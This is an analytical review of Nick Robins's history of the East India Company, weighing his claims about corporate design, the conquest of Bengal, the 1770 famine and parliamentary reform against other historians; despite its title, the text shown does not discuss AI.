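# Nick Robins's History of the East India Company and Its Lessons for Corporate Power and AI

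## The book and the company it describes

The English East India Company was a trading corporation that London merchants founded in 1600 under a grant from Queen Elizabeth I. For most of its existence it shipped pepper, cotton cloth and tea from Asia to Britain. In the middle of the eighteenth century it also began to conquer and tax large parts of India, and it ruled there until 1858. In his history *The Corporation That Changed the World* (2006, second edition 2012), Nick Robins treats it as a company, with shareholders, a board, a share price and a head office.

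Robins trained as a historian and ran socially responsible investment funds in Britain, according to an interview in India Writes, *The East India Company can’t be wished away*. He came to work in the City of London, the financial district, in 2000, as the dot-com bubble was bursting and shortly before the Enron and WorldCom frauds came to light. The Company's headquarters had stood a short walk away, on Leadenhall Street, for more than two hundred years. Robins looked for the site and found no sign or plaque. He wanted to know why London had forgotten what had once been the world's most powerful corporation, and then what its record meant for the companies of his own day. He thought that none of the countless histories of the Company covered its social record as a corporation.

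The publisher's synopsis of the first edition, carried by the bookseller Blackwell's, presents the book as a popular history. The financial crisis of 2007–08 gave Robins closer parallels for the expanded edition, where he compares the Company's appeal to the government for money in 1772 with the rescues of Lloyds and the Royal Bank of Scotland. He also discusses how an Indian entrepreneur relaunched the Company's name in 2010. In the 2012 introduction, he names four forces that he thinks determined the Company's effect on society: finance, technology, scale and regulation.

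Robins argues that people should judge the Company as a profit-making business that created great wealth and caused immense suffering. He sees in it a permanent struggle, common to all corporations, between "the logic of exchange and the desire for domination". Warren Hastings, the Company's first Governor-General in India, sponsored the first English translation of the Bhagavad Gita and monopolised Bengal's salt and opium for the Company's benefit. Robins gives the monopolies far more weight because he judges the Company mainly by its core business. He has a good reply to the charge that this imposes modern values on the past, which is that Adam Smith, Edmund Burke and Karl Marx all attacked the Company while it still existed.

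The main stages of its life were these:

- **1600:** Elizabeth I charters a company of London merchants to trade with Asia.
- **1657:** The Company obtains a new charter and a permanent capital.
- **1709:** It completes a merger with a rival company that Parliament had backed in 1698.
- **1757–65:** Its army defeats the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, and the Mughal emperor later grants it the diwani, the right to collect and manage Bengal's taxes.
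- **1773–84:** Parliament passes laws to control it.
- **1813–33:** Parliament ends its monopoly of trade with India, and then its trading altogether.
- **1858:** The Crown takes over its government of India after a great rebellion.
- **1874:** The Company ceases to exist.

### How the Company worked

The Company depended on its charter, which the Crown granted at first and Parliament later. A charter ran for a limited period, usually 20 years, and the Crown could revoke it if the Company broke the terms. The state granted charters to private ventures that also served a public purpose, in this case winning England a share of the Asian trade. The Company had to keep justifying its charter with customs revenue, loans and presents at court. After the merger of 1709, its entire capital of £3.2 million was on loan to the government.

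The monopoly was the most valuable of these privileges. It covered all trade between England and the lands beyond the Cape of Good Hope, which gave the Company a captive market at home. Abroad it had to compete with the Portuguese, the Dutch and the French, and smugglers and unlicensed English traders took small shares of its trade. The charter also allowed the Company to mint coins overseas, hold courts in its settlements and wage war.

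Unlike most earlier chartered companies, the East India Company was a joint-stock company, which pooled its shareholders' money and traded on its own account. In a "regulated" company, members traded with their own money and paid fees for shared docks and warehouses, much as in a guild. At first the East India Company raised a separate fund for each voyage. The first fund raised £68,373 from 218 investors and paid for four small ships, which sailed in February 1601.

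The permanent fund came out of a crisis. Oliver Cromwell had refused to renew the Company's charter in 1653, competitors rushed in, and profits collapsed. In January 1657 the directors voted to wind the Company up, which Robins thinks effectively forced Cromwell to act. By October they had a new charter and a permanent joint stock of £740,000, although investors subscribed only half of it at first. From then on the capital stayed in the business between voyages, and investors who wanted to leave could sell their shares. Robins dates the Company's life as a modern corporation from this point.

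Shareholders also had limited liability, meaning they could lose only what they had paid in. A person who knew nothing about pepper could therefore invest alongside merchants who knew the trade. But, as Robins points out, limited liability also gives shareholders less reason to worry about what the managers are doing with their money.

By the early eighteenth century the Company had settled rules for choosing those managers. Anyone with at least £500 of stock had one vote, whatever the size of the holding. Voters met every quarter, and each April more than a thousand of them elected the 24 directors, who had to own at least £2,000 of stock. Until 1784 the shareholders could also overrule the directors' decisions. The directors met every Wednesday under a chairman chosen from among themselves, and they divided the work among ten committees, with a Secret Committee for wartime strategy.

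This was unusual. The Company's great rival, the Dutch East India Company or VOC, began in 1602 with ten times as much capital, but its ordinary shareholders had no say in who ran it. If they were unhappy, they could only sell their shares. When the VOC's charter came up for renewal in 1622, discontented Dutch investors cited the English company as the model.

The arrangements in Asia were looser. A recruit served five years as a "writer", or clerk, and three as a "factor", and then rose through the ranks of merchant by seniority. The salary barely covered living expenses, so the Company allowed employees to trade privately within Asia for their own profit, while it kept the route to Europe for itself. This cost the Company little and gave people a reason to stay in postings where more than half of them died. It also meant that every official had his own business and could use the Company's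 power to help it. Economists call this an agency problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests rather than their own.

Distance made the problem much worse. The directors could specify the thread, weave, colour and stiffness of the cloth they wanted, but a round trip to India took up to two years. If a governor in Madras picked a quarrel with a local ruler, the directors would learn of it months later, and their reply would take months more. So they left local managers a good deal of freedom in carrying out orders, including in how to deal with the governments around them.

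### The mother of the modern corporation?

Robins states in the book that the Company "is the mother of the modern corporation". In his lecture *This Imperious Company* (2008), he said a little more cautiously that it "can be seen as" the mother. The Company certainly resembled a modern corporation. Its owners were investors who did not manage it, a board ran it from a head office, and the market priced its shares daily. Its shareholders also elected the whole board annually, a practice that Britain's corporate governance code began to call for only in 2010.

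Robins acknowledges that the East India Company differed from modern corporations. Founding a company is now close to a basic right in market economies, and a company can last for ever, whereas the East India Company held a temporary privilege. Few firms today have a legal monopoly, and no ordinary company has the right to wage war. England usually had fewer than 20 corporations in the Company's time, and the Company alone accounted for 13 to 15 per cent of Britain's imports between 1699 and 1774. In June 1720, during the boom in South Sea Company shares and a few months before the crash, Parliament banned new joint-stock companies without its explicit approval, and the ban lasted 105 years.

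That ban weakens the word "mother" more than Robins allows, because for a century the law hindered the creation of successors to the Company. The companies that filled the nineteenth-century economy were formed under general incorporation, which did away with the special charter central to the Company's design. The Company was also not clearly the first. Robins himself writes that the VOC was the first joint-stock company with shares that traded on an open market. He gives the English company priority because its shareholders could vote, but plenty of modern corporations issue shares with few or no votes, so voting is an unreliable test of modernity.

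Some scholars are more sympathetic to the claim. According to the University of Auckland's *New insights into the making of the modern company revealed* (2022), the legal scholar Susan Watson argues that the modern company emerged much earlier than most accounts say, and she draws on the Company's history to explain what a modern company is. The organisation researchers Clegg and colleagues (2016) hold that the Company established many elements of the template for running a multinational. But they cite Robins for the idea that it pioneered today's corporate model, so on that point they agree with him but add no new evidence. It is safer to say that the Company was an early and remarkably complete example of a shareholder-owned multinational. Robins's comparisons don't require a stronger claim, because the Company could have the same weaknesses as modern companies without being their ancestor.

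Down To Earth magazine's *Review of the book The Corporation That Changed the World* praised Robins for explaining the politics of how the Company colonised the East, but complained that he left out the theory of imperialism associated with J. A. Hobson and Lenin, which traces empire to weak demand at home and the power of finance capital. This describes the book fairly, since Robins explains conquest mostly by the design of one institution and says less about capitalism as a whole. In another magazine review, *Nick Robins, The Corporation That Changed the World*, Ansell (2014) focused on the famines under British rule and the lack of a memorial in London. He also credited the Company with half of the world's trade in the mid-eighteenth century, which cannot be right because it carried about a seventh of the imports of one medium-sized European economy.

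The historian Philip Stern has doubts about comparing the Company with modern corporations. His *The English East India Company and the Modern Corporation* (2016) surveyed how writers, especially in law and business, had used the Company's history, and found no agreement on what the comparisons meant. Robins's book illustrates the disagreement. He concludes from the Company's history that corporations need firmer public control, but the Liberty Fund, an American foundation that promotes free markets, put the book on the reading list for *The East India Company and the Birth of the Modern Corporation*, a colloquium that treated the Company as a model of state interference and of how politics enters corporate decisions.

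### A government from the start

Stern had raised a more serious difficulty five years earlier. In *The Company-State* (2011), he argued that the Company had been a political body all along, disputing the familiar story that merchants won a battle at Plassey in 1757 and unexpectedly gained an empire. Towns, universities and guilds in early modern England were also corporations that governed their members, and the Company did the same overseas.

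Peers (2012), a review that found Stern's book persuasive, lists some of the evidence. In 1687 the Company gave Madras a municipal council on the model of Plymouth's, with a mayor and twelve aldermen. It executed people on St Helena and set up Admiralty courts that could seize the property of British subjects. Officials in Madras even decided who could carry an umbrella. By the late 1680s the Company had put down a rebellion at Bombay and was at war with Siam and the Nawab, or governor, of Bengal.

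The two historians sometimes describe the same events differently. In 1715 the Company sent an embassy under John Surman to the Mughal emperor, who eventually granted it a set of decrees. Robins describes these as duty-free trading rights. In Stern's account, Surman asked for trading concessions, but he also wanted the right to mint coins at Madras and Bombay, permanent control of the towns around Calcutta, and the power to punish Mughal subjects who committed crimes in the Company's territory in Bengal. The two also differ over a letter of December 1687, written when Sir Josiah Child dominated the Company. It told officials in Madras to build "a politie of Civil and Military power". Robins quotes it as the vision of one overreaching executive, whose war with the Mughals he calls "complete madness". Stern uses the phrase as the title of a chapter on the Company's ordinary diplomacy and expansion.

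Robins left *The Company-State* off the select bibliography of his 2012 edition, but most of his facts are consistent with it. He never says that the early Company was peaceful, and he reports its right to make war, Child's campaign, and the advice of a governor of Bombay in 1677 to trade sword in hand. *The Company-State* does weaken his account of how the Company changed over time. Robins writes that after Child the directors turned back to commerce, until something "went radically awry in the 1750s". If the directors were asking for mints and criminal courts in 1716, the period between Child and the conquest of Bengal was less purely commercial than he suggests.

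Still, governing a few coastal towns is very different from taxing more than ten million people, and a claim to authority that dates from the seventeenth century cannot by itself explain why the great expansion began in the 1750s. Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, takes a position between the two. She studied the records of 16,740 meetings of the Company's managers and shareholders between 1678 and 1795, and found that the Company at first described its authority as a privilege on loan from Crown and Parliament, but came to claim it as its own right as it grew through wars. On this evidence, the Company did change, although it was already more than a trading body when the change began.

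Stern does not deny that the Company wanted profit. According to the publisher's summary of *The Company-State*, he argues that it was "concerned not simply with the bottom line" but also with how to govern. Shareholders still expected dividends and officials still sought private fortunes, so Robins can still ask how those interests shaped the way the Company used its power. The objection is stronger against Robins's general lesson that every corporation has a dormant hunger for conquest, which emerges when circumstances allow. The Company held courts, coined money and had the right to make war long before Plassey, so its conquests are weaker evidence about companies that have none of those powers.

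## Why the Company turned from trade to conquest

The Company had been exporting goods from Bengal for about a century when it took over the province's government between 1757 and 1765. Robins thinks many explanations rely too much on circumstances, such as the slow mail between London and Calcutta, or on the greed of particular men. He focuses on the corporation's design and describes four forces, each with a good side and a harmful one.

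| Force | The good it can do | The harm it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Raises large amounts of capital | Encourages speculation, because owners and managers are different people |
| Technology | Raises productivity by putting inventions to organised use | Exploits society and the environment |
| Scale | Lowers costs through mass production and exchange | Reduces economic diversity and pushes up prices |
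| Regulation | Keeps companies honest and answerable to the public | Breeds corruption and collusion between company and state |

In his last chapter, Robins attributes the harm to three design flaws shared by the Company and today's global corporations. Executives and investors are tempted to speculate, the company tries to become a monopoly, and its victims have no automatic remedy. These flaws match the harmful sides of finance, scale and regulation. None matches technology, probably because Robins sees it mainly as how a company turns its capital into power. He uses "technology" broadly, to include the Company's armed ships and use of force.

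The list cannot predict what a given company will do, because every force can push either way. It is useful only if the forces can be found in the events.

### Adam Smith's diagnosis

Robins takes the idea of blaming the Company's design from Adam Smith, who was finishing *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) when the Company ran out of money. Writing about the Company's employees in India, Smith said in Book IV that he meant to censure "the system of government, the situation in which they are placed", not their character. He thought their loudest critics would probably have behaved no better.

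Smith's explanation began with the Company's conflict of interest as both ruler and merchant. A ruler who lives on land taxes wants his subjects to prosper, so he wants their goods to sell for a high price, while a merchant wants to buy those goods cheaply. Smith expected merchants to choose the quick trading profit even when the taxes were worth more in the long run.

Smith thought the employees had worse incentives than the Company. The Company owned Bengal and stood to lose if the province was ruined, whereas an employee wanted to make his fortune and go home, after which he would not care if an earthquake swallowed the country. The directors could forbid private trade, but Smith thought it foolish to expect clerks ten thousand miles away, on modest salaries, to obey. They would go on trading in secret and use the courts and the government to ruin their competitors. He also expected their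 monopolies to do more damage than the Company's own, which covered only goods for Europe, because the employees could monopolize anything, including food.

In *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith traced part of the Company's trouble to its joint-stock form. He expected "negligence and profusion" in the management of any such company because directors look after other people's money and most shareholders collect their dividends without learning much about the business. Robins builds his account of finance on this argument.

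Smith was not a neutral observer of the Company, which Donoghue (2024), in *Adam Smith on the “Wretched Spirit of Monopoly” in the East Indies*, describes as the complete embodiment of the mercantile system that Smith had set out to attack. Smith's argument in *Book IV* is also mostly about how the Company governed Bengal. He says much less about why it took Bengal, so Robins has to rely on the history for that.

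### How the Company took Bengal

By the late 1730s about two-thirds of the Company's imports came from Bengal, mostly cotton and silk cloth. But Asian merchants still handled most of the province's exports, and the Company had to pay for its purchases largely in silver. Its main advantage was the emperor's decree of 1717, which allowed the Company's president in Calcutta to issue passes that exempted goods from customs duty. The decree did not list the goods, but it was generally understood to cover only exports.

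Almost immediately, the president began giving employees passes for their private trade and selling passes to Asian merchants, which deprived the Nawab of revenue. This was the regulatory force at its most harmful, because the Company was using a privilege granted by the state against the state. Bengal's rulers could still retaliate at this stage, and Robins lists seven years between 1727 and 1749 in which they made the Company pay extra duty.

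In the early 1750s commercial troubles added to the pressure. French traders were taking business from the English, and the Company fell out with the brokers who supplied its cloth. Its share price fell from £197 in December 1752 to £133 in January 1757, and the dividend dropped from 8.6 to 5.8 per cent. In 1752 Robert Orme, a leading Company merchant in Calcutta, wrote to his friend Robert Clive in Madras that it would be a good deed to hang the Nawab. Clive had joined the Company as a clerk and discovered a talent for war while fighting the French in southern India.

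Siraj-ud-Daula became Nawab of Bengal in April 1756, at the age of 21. He told the Company to demolish its fortifications, stop selling passes to Asian traders and stop sheltering his enemies. It refused, and in June he captured Calcutta. The Company's council at Madras sent Clive north with troops and Royal Navy ships. It ordered him to recover the city, but also to join forces with anyone in Bengal who resented the Nawab or had a claim to his throne. The Company had already profited from backing rival princes in the south, a technique the French had pioneered.

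Clive's allies included Mir Jafar, a general whom the Nawab had removed as army paymaster; the Jagat Seths, the greatest bankers in northern India; and Amir Chand, a merchant who had supplied the Company for years. Accounts differ on who approached whom. Robins argues that the Bengali conspirators thought they were hiring foreign soldiers for a palace coup and could control them afterwards. They had some reason to think so, since the previous Nawab had seized power in a coup and the court had carried on much as before. Amir Chand demanded a twentieth of the treasury for his continued support, so Clive drew up two treaties. The fake one, on red paper, bore an admiral's forged signature and promised Amir Chand the money, while the real one, on white paper, left him out.

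At Plassey on 23 June 1757, about 3,000 Company infantry defeated perhaps 50,000 of the Nawab's men, largely because the Company had made deals with leading men on the other side. Mir Jafar became Nawab. The Company received £2.5 million and land around Calcutta, and Clive legally took £234,000 for himself. Robins calls this an extreme form of corporate takeover and compares Clive's reward to a chief executive's bonus for a big acquisition. The comparison fits the incentives well but the method badly, because shareholders can reject a takeover bid. Robins classes the army and the ships as technology.

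The next war supports Robins's argument better. In 1760 the Company replaced Mir Jafar with his son-in-law, Mir Kasim, who responded to the abuse of passes by abolishing internal customs duties for everybody. The Company's goods remained untaxed, but it lost its advantage over local traders, so it went to war. In October 1764, at Buxar, it defeated Mir Kasim and his allies, the ruler of neighbouring Awadh and the Mughal emperor. The Company's motive makes it hard to see the war as self-defence. It is also hard to see it as the work of one adventurer, because Clive was in England when it began.

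In August 1765 Clive, now back in India, obtained the diwani from the defeated emperor. He calculated that after paying the emperor's tribute and the Nawab's expenses, the Company would clear £1,650,900 a year, a margin of 49 per cent. Over the next six years it made a surplus of about £4 million, roughly 40 per cent of his forecast.

The directors told their officials to spend the surplus on Bengal cloth for Britain and to send the rest to China to buy tea, so Bengal's taxes now paid for its exports. The Company also used its new power against the weavers by forbidding other merchants to buy the kinds of cloth it wanted. According to one estimate Robins cites, it paid 15 to 40 per cent less than the public market price. This is the clearest example of its drive for monopoly, because it had wanted cheaper cloth for decades but had never before been able to dictate the price.

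### The share bubble, the famine and the appeal for aid

News of the diwani reached London in April 1766, when the Company's shares stood at £165. Clive had already written to tell his agents to buy. At the June meeting the directors defeated a motion to raise the dividend from 6 to 8 per cent. Over the summer speculators bought enough stock to win a September vote raising it to 10 per cent against the directors' wishes. In May 1767 the shareholders voted for 12.5 per cent, but Parliament capped the dividend at 10 per cent and the government took £400,000 a year.

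The shares reached £276 in December 1768 and were still at £273 in May 1769, when a ship brought word of renewed war in southern India. They lost £43 in a month and, apart from a brief recovery, kept falling until they reached £122 in July 1784. The episode is a clear example of the speculative flaw, because Clive's forecasts had helped to inflate the price and he had bought shares before other investors knew about the diwani.

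That summer the monsoon failed in Bengal. The drought lasted until January 1770 and destroyed up to half the crops, and floods followed in the east. Robins argues that the Company had made Bengal much less able to survive a drought. Tax collection had risen from £606,000 in the year before the diwani to £2.5 million two years later. As famine spread, Company employees bought up rice, and one junior employee made more than £60,000. A rupee bought about 240 pounds of rice at the start and 6 pounds by June 1770. The Company spent 90,000 rupees on relief for a population of some 30 million, while collecting over 17 million rupees a year in revenue.

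The evidence on taxes is stronger than the evidence on grain. Much of the detail about profiteering comes from a letter in the *Gentleman's Magazine* signed only "J.C.", although Hastings also concluded that market manipulation had made food scarce, and blamed local merchants for it. The Company's own correspondence documents the tax collection. Officials in Calcutta told the directors in February 1771 that revenue had risen slightly despite the deaths, and Hastings later admitted that officials had used violence to keep it up.

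There are no full records of the deaths, so estimates vary widely. In 1772 Hastings estimated 10 million, about a third of the population, while the writer Horace Walpole put the figure at three million. The historian Rajat Datta has re-examined the data and suggests 1.2 million. Much depends on how far one extends the reports from particular districts, where death rates varied greatly. Up to a quarter of the people died in Birbhum, and more than half the peasants died in parts of Purnea. The drought was worst in the west and north-west, so applying the rates from the hardest-hit districts to all of Bengal would greatly overstate the total.

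Robins believes that good management could have prevented great loss of life, and points out that Mughal rulers had banned food exports, cut taxes and handed out grain in earlier famines. He probably overstates the contrast, since he also mentions a terrible famine in 1631, when the Mughals were at the height of their power. He also repeats a Victorian count of 34 famines in 120 years of British rule against 17 in the previous two thousand years, a weak comparison because earlier famines left far fewer records. But the Company had the money to cut taxes and buy food, and chose to do very little of either.

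In March 1771, the same month that the *Gentleman's Magazine* reported on the misery in Bengal, shareholders finally raised the dividend to 12.5 per cent. The Company couldn't afford it. By then its military and commercial spending in Bengal was 50 per cent above its revenue there. It was also borrowing from its own employees, who handed over the fortunes they had made in India at the Company's expense in return for bills that it had to pay in London.

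In June 1772 the failure of a Scottish banker set off a credit crisis across Europe. The Company owed more than £1.5 million on its bills, £300,000 to the Bank of England and nearly £1 million in taxes. By August the directors were secretly telling the government that they needed at least £1 million. Speculation was only part of the reason for the Company's trouble. On a capital of £3.2 million, raising the dividend from 6 to 12.5 per cent cost about £208,000 a year, roughly half of what the government was taking from the Company. The cost of war and the waste in Bengal probably did more damage, which suggests that the agency problem mattered more than shareholders' greed.

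### The drain of wealth

The "drain" is the wealth that left India with nothing in return. The narrow definition covers goods that the Company bought with Indian taxes, and the broad one adds the private fortunes of its employees. Burke put the drain at £1.2 million a year in 1783. In the 1960s N. K. Sinha calculated an average of £1.6 million for 1757–80, and Datta more recently estimated £1 million for the years from Plassey to 1794. Robins thinks all three estimates are too low, because they leave out what the Company gained by forcing suppliers to accept less than the market price.

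The estimates are fairly close, and the main dispute is over what the money did in Britain. The American historian Brooks Adams claimed at the end of the nineteenth century that plunder from Bengal made the Industrial Revolution possible, and Indian nationalists took up his argument. Modern Indian historians are more cautious, and one whom Robins quotes thinks it highly unlikely that private fortunes from India did much to finance industry.

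Robins tries to defend the link between wealth taken from Asia and Britain's industrialisation by looking at the whole economy instead of individual fortunes. He cites the economist Utsa Patnaik, who calculated that the drain from Asia rose from 1.7 per cent of Britain's national income in 1770 to 3.5 per cent in 1800. Together with the surplus from the West Indies, it was equivalent in 1801 to over 86 per cent of the capital that Britain formed out of its own savings. Much of that combined sum came from Caribbean slavery, however. The figures show that the transfer was large enough to matter to Britain, but not that it built the factories, since Britain could have spent the surplus on country houses, wars or sugar.

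### Rival explanations

Distance weakened the directors' control. The Company banned large presents in 1764, but the following February the Calcutta council collected £114,000 in gifts from a new Nawab. The directors also forbade a private monopoly in salt, betel nut and tobacco that Clive had set up for senior employees, but it continued for about two more years. But faster letters would not have solved the problem. In 1764 Laurence Sulivan, the leading director, wanted to end the employees' trade inside Bengal. The shareholders knew this trade was causing disorder, but they removed him and sent Clive back to India. Smith wrote in *Book IV* that even perfect information would not necessarily stop the employees' abuses.

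Bad character explains the turn to conquest even less. The council in Calcutta kept replacing nawabs after Clive left. Even Sulivan, whom contemporaries thought fairly honest, lost heavily in the crash of 1769 and sent his son to Bengal to restore the family fortune.

The decline of the Mughal Empire is a much stronger rival explanation. The Company's design had changed little since 1709, so it cannot explain why conquest came in 1757 rather than earlier. When Child went to war with the Mughals in the 1680s, a company of much the same kind lost badly. Since then, Bengal's governors had gained control of both the army and the taxes, which the emperors had deliberately kept in separate hands. Maratha armies from western India had raided the province through most of the 1740s. The wars between Britain and France had also brought soldiers and warships to India.

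Robins accepts all this, and his idea of a dormant urge to conquer leaves room for it. On that view, the Company's design helps explain why it exploited the opening, while Mughal weakness and the French wars explain the timing. This theory is more modest than the one he usually argues for, and better. However, the Dutch company conquered much of Indonesia even though its ordinary shareholders had no vote, so pressure from voting shareholders can't be essential to corporate conquest. Each company did have a monopoly and the power to make war.

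The sociologist Emily Erikson raises a different issue, which is that the agency problem seems to have been good for business. In *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (2006), Erikson and Bearman reconstructed the routes of 4,572 Company voyages. They identified captains who traded for themselves by their long stays in Asia and their repeated trips between ports there. Then they removed those voyages from the network of ports and compared the result with removing similar voyages by captains who had followed the rules. Without the private traders, the network for 1712, 1720 and 1728 split into two unconnected parts. The private traders were also twice as likely as other captains to find new ports.

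Erikson goes further in *Between Monopoly and Free Trade* and calls the decentralised structure that private trade created the "central pillar" of the Company's commercial growth. In her account, captains shared market news, and the Company gained from opportunities its directors would have missed. Ruef (2015) reports in *Review of Between Monopoly and Free Trade* her estimate that captains chose nearly half their ports on information from other crews and less than a fifth on formal orders. He points out that she may have undercounted how often captains obeyed orders, because orders often named a whole region and she counted only its largest trading post. She also had no data on Dutch routes, so she cannot show directly that private trade put the English ahead.

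Even with those limits, the finding counts against the view that divided loyalties are inherently a defect, but it counts less against Robins's account of Bengal. Erikson concentrates on the years from 1660 to 1740 and on ships' captains, who had to find willing buyers and sellers in ports that others governed. After Plassey, Company officials on land could use soldiers and courts to set their own terms. Robins says that private trade and bribery were manageable while the Company had competitors and local rulers could still discipline it. By removing the Nawab's authority, the Company removed the main check on its own employees. At the end of the 1760s, its directors complained that they had "only exchanged a certain profit in commerce for a precarious one in revenue".

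## How Parliament curbed the Company, and the reforms Robins proposes

With the Nawab powerless, Parliament was the main body left that could discipline the Company, but it had reasons to hesitate. Many politicians regarded the charter as a property right and thought breaking it would endanger other corporations. They also worried about patronage. Jobs in India seemed to guarantee quick riches, so if either the Crown or Parliament gained the power to fill them, it might dominate British politics. Robins thinks politicians designed their reforms as much to keep the balance of power in Britain as to end misgovernment in India.

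### The rescue of 1773

The directors asked Lord North's government for a loan of £1.5 million and the freedom to resume dividends once they had repaid half. They got £1.4 million, with a 6 per cent cap on dividends until they had repaid all of it. They also had to accept the Regulating Act, which changed who made decisions in London and Bengal.

In London, the Act raised the shareholding needed to vote from £500 to £1,000, which disenfranchised 1,246 of the 2,153 shareholders. The largest shareholders gained extra votes, up to four for those with £10,000. Shareholders now elected a quarter of the directors each year instead of all of them. North hoped that larger shareholders would behave better, but Robins thinks the change only made it easier for a few men who had come home rich from India to take over the Company.

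The Act created a Governor-General of Bengal, who also had authority over Madras and Bombay. His decisions needed a majority vote in a council of five, and Parliament chose three of the members. Ministers gained the right to read the Company's letters from India. An official who accepted a present had to forfeit twice its value.

Warren Hastings, the first Governor-General, soon clashed with the three newcomers. Their leader, Philip Francis, thought him corrupt, and in 1780 Hastings shot and wounded Francis in a duel. A more serious problem was that neither the directors nor Parliament could remove Hastings. The directors voted to recall him in 1776 and Parliament in 1782, but the shareholders overruled both votes, the second by 428 to 75. The directors also kept asking Hastings for both higher moral standards and more money. The historian Thomas Macaulay later wrote that Hastings had to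 disregard one demand or the other, and chose "to neglect the sermons and to find the rupees".

North's rescue also included the Tea Act, which let the Company sell its surplus tea directly to America. Colonists already resented the British duty on tea, and now they feared a monopoly too. Some of their pamphlets cited the famine in Bengal as proof of how the Company treated people. In December 1773 protesters threw 90,000 pounds of the Company's tea into Boston harbour.

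### Fox's bill and Pitt's Act

By 1783 the Company was asking for aid again. Edmund Burke had once defended its charter against North, but his work on a parliamentary inquiry into Bengal changed his mind. He and Charles James Fox proposed to replace the directors with seven commissioners appointed by Parliament. The shareholders would still own the Company but would have no say in running it. The Commons passed the bill by large majorities. The Company campaigned against it as an attack on chartered rights and a grab for patronage. George III, who hated Fox, let it be known that he would treat any peer who voted for it as an enemy, and the Lords rejected it.

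The next Prime Minister, William Pitt the Younger, was more subtle. His India Act of 1784 let the directors keep their posts and patronage, but it set up a Board of Control, five men appointed by the King, with power to "superintend, direct and control" the Company's civil and military affairs in India. The Crown could now recall any official there, and the shareholders lost their veto over the directors. Pitt also let the Company borrow more so that it could keep paying an 8 per cent dividend. Robins thinks this worked because the Company cared more about money than about political power.

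The Act also declared that "schemes of conquest" in India were repugnant to the nation. The declaration had very little effect. By Robins's own figures, Britain controlled just over 7 per cent of the subcontinent in 1784 and 62 per cent in 1856. This is awkward for his argument that the Company's design drove it to conquer, because most of the conquest came after ministers had taken charge. He points out that once private trade had ended, the army offered ambitious men their last chance of a fortune in India. That explains why officers wanted war, but ministers wanted territory too. In 1799 the Governor-General, Richard Wellesley, wrote to Henry Dundas at the Board of Control that he hoped to gratify Dundas's "voracious appetite for lands and fortresses".

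### The end of trade and rule

In 1813 Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India, opening a market that British cotton manufacturers wanted. The Company had asked the government for a £2.5 million loan the year before and was in no position to resist. Parliament let it keep its monopoly of trade with China for another 20 years. In 1833 Parliament ended that monopoly too and ordered the Company to close its commercial business, but the Company continued to govern India as the state's agent.

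The shareholders accepted this by 477 votes to 52 because the terms were generous. Their dividend rose from 10 to 10.5 per cent, guaranteed for 40 years and paid out of Indian taxes. After that, they would receive £200 for every £100 of stock.

In 1857 soldiers in the Company's Bengal army mutinied, and the revolt spread across northern India. Parliament transferred the government of India to the Crown the next year. The Company continued to exist with a clerk and a few directors, doing little except pay the dividend, until the government bought out the shareholders on the promised terms in 1874. The £6 million of stock became £12 million of debt, which the government charged to India, so Indian taxpayers paid the interest.

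### Control without justice

Robins thinks Parliament gained control of the Company without holding its leaders accountable. In 1773 a committee under General John Burgoyne concluded that Clive had acquired his fortune from Plassey illegally. Clive's allies in the Commons amended the motion against him until it was harmless, and the House then praised his "great and meritorious service".

Burke pursued Hastings through impeachment, an old procedure in which the Commons brings charges and the Lords judge them. The trial opened in February 1788. Burke attacked what he called "geographical morality", the idea that extortion or bribery mattered less in India than in England. Hastings's best defence was that harsh measures had saved the Company, a plea that would have carried little weight in an ordinary criminal court. The Lords heard the case on only 149 days in seven years, and in April 1795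 they acquitted him of all charges.

Robins blames the acquittal partly on Burke, whose 20 charges were badly drafted and far too broad. Hastings had undeniably taken presents, which his contract forbade, and he had given the opium contract cheaply to the son of the Company's chairman. Robins thinks the criminal courts should have dealt with those two matters separately. This seems right, and if so, the acquittal is weaker evidence that nobody could have held the Company's men to account.

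The state also had money at stake. In 1781 the Company bought ten more years of monopoly with £400,000 and a promise of three-quarters of its surplus profits. In the first half of the nineteenth century, the duty on tea brought in about a tenth of Britain's tax revenue. The tea trade depended on Indian opium that private merchants smuggled into China, and a parliamentary committee of the early 1830s advised against giving up "so important a source of revenue" as the Company's opium monopoly in Bengal.

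Pitt was also generous to the Company's officials. Some had privately lent money to the Nawab of Arcot, in southern India, at extortionate rates. Fox's bill would have cancelled these debts, but Pitt's Act set up a fund to repay them. By 1804 the creditors had received almost £3.7 million.

### The Armenian merchants

A few victims did win. In March 1768 Harry Verelst, Clive's successor as governor of Bengal, had four Armenian merchants arrested, including Gregore Cojamaul and Johannes Padre Rafael. They spent more than five months in jail and were released without charge, but by then the Company had barred Armenians from Bengal's internal trade. Cojamaul and Rafael sailed to England and petitioned the directors, who rebuffed them. In July 1770 they sued Verelst for damages.

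The merchants first had to persuade the English courts that they could hear a case about events in India. In December 1774 a London jury found Verelst liable for false imprisonment and awarded Rafael £5,000, which a retrial cut to £4,000. Cojamaul won £3,200, and a third merchant, Wuscan Estephan, won £2,500 in 1777. Verelst also had to pay heavy legal costs, and he died abroad, hiding from his creditors.

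Robins says the case established the principle of "extraterritorial liability for corporate malpractice", meaning that victims could sue in a company's home country over what it had done abroad. This slightly overstates the result, because the merchants sued Verelst himself, which makes the case a stronger precedent for holding executives liable than for holding companies liable. The merchants were also rich enough to spend years in London. In 1782, peasants from Dinajpur walked to Calcutta to complain of crushing taxes and violent collectors, and the Company dismissed their petition as "frivolous".

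### Smith, Burke and Dempster

Contemporaries disagreed about what should replace the Company's power. Adam Smith wanted to open the Indian trade to everyone and thought the Company would never be fit to govern. He would have confined joint-stock companies mostly to banking, insurance, canals and water supply.

Parliament eventually opened the trade, but on terms that Smith would have disliked. In 1813 it raised the import duty on Indian calicoes to 78 per cent, while British cotton poured into India. Dhaka's cloth exports to Britain stopped within four years, and the city's population fell from 150,000 to 20,000 by 1840. Robins blames the tariffs, but he also says that a Lancashire mill worker in 1793 could produce 400 times as much as an Indian weaver. If that is even roughly true, tariff-free trade would have ruined many weavers too. Competition did not improve matters in China either.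 Opium exports from India rose from about 23,600 chests in the last season of the Company's China trade to 35,700 five years later, as private firms such as Jardine Matheson took over the market.

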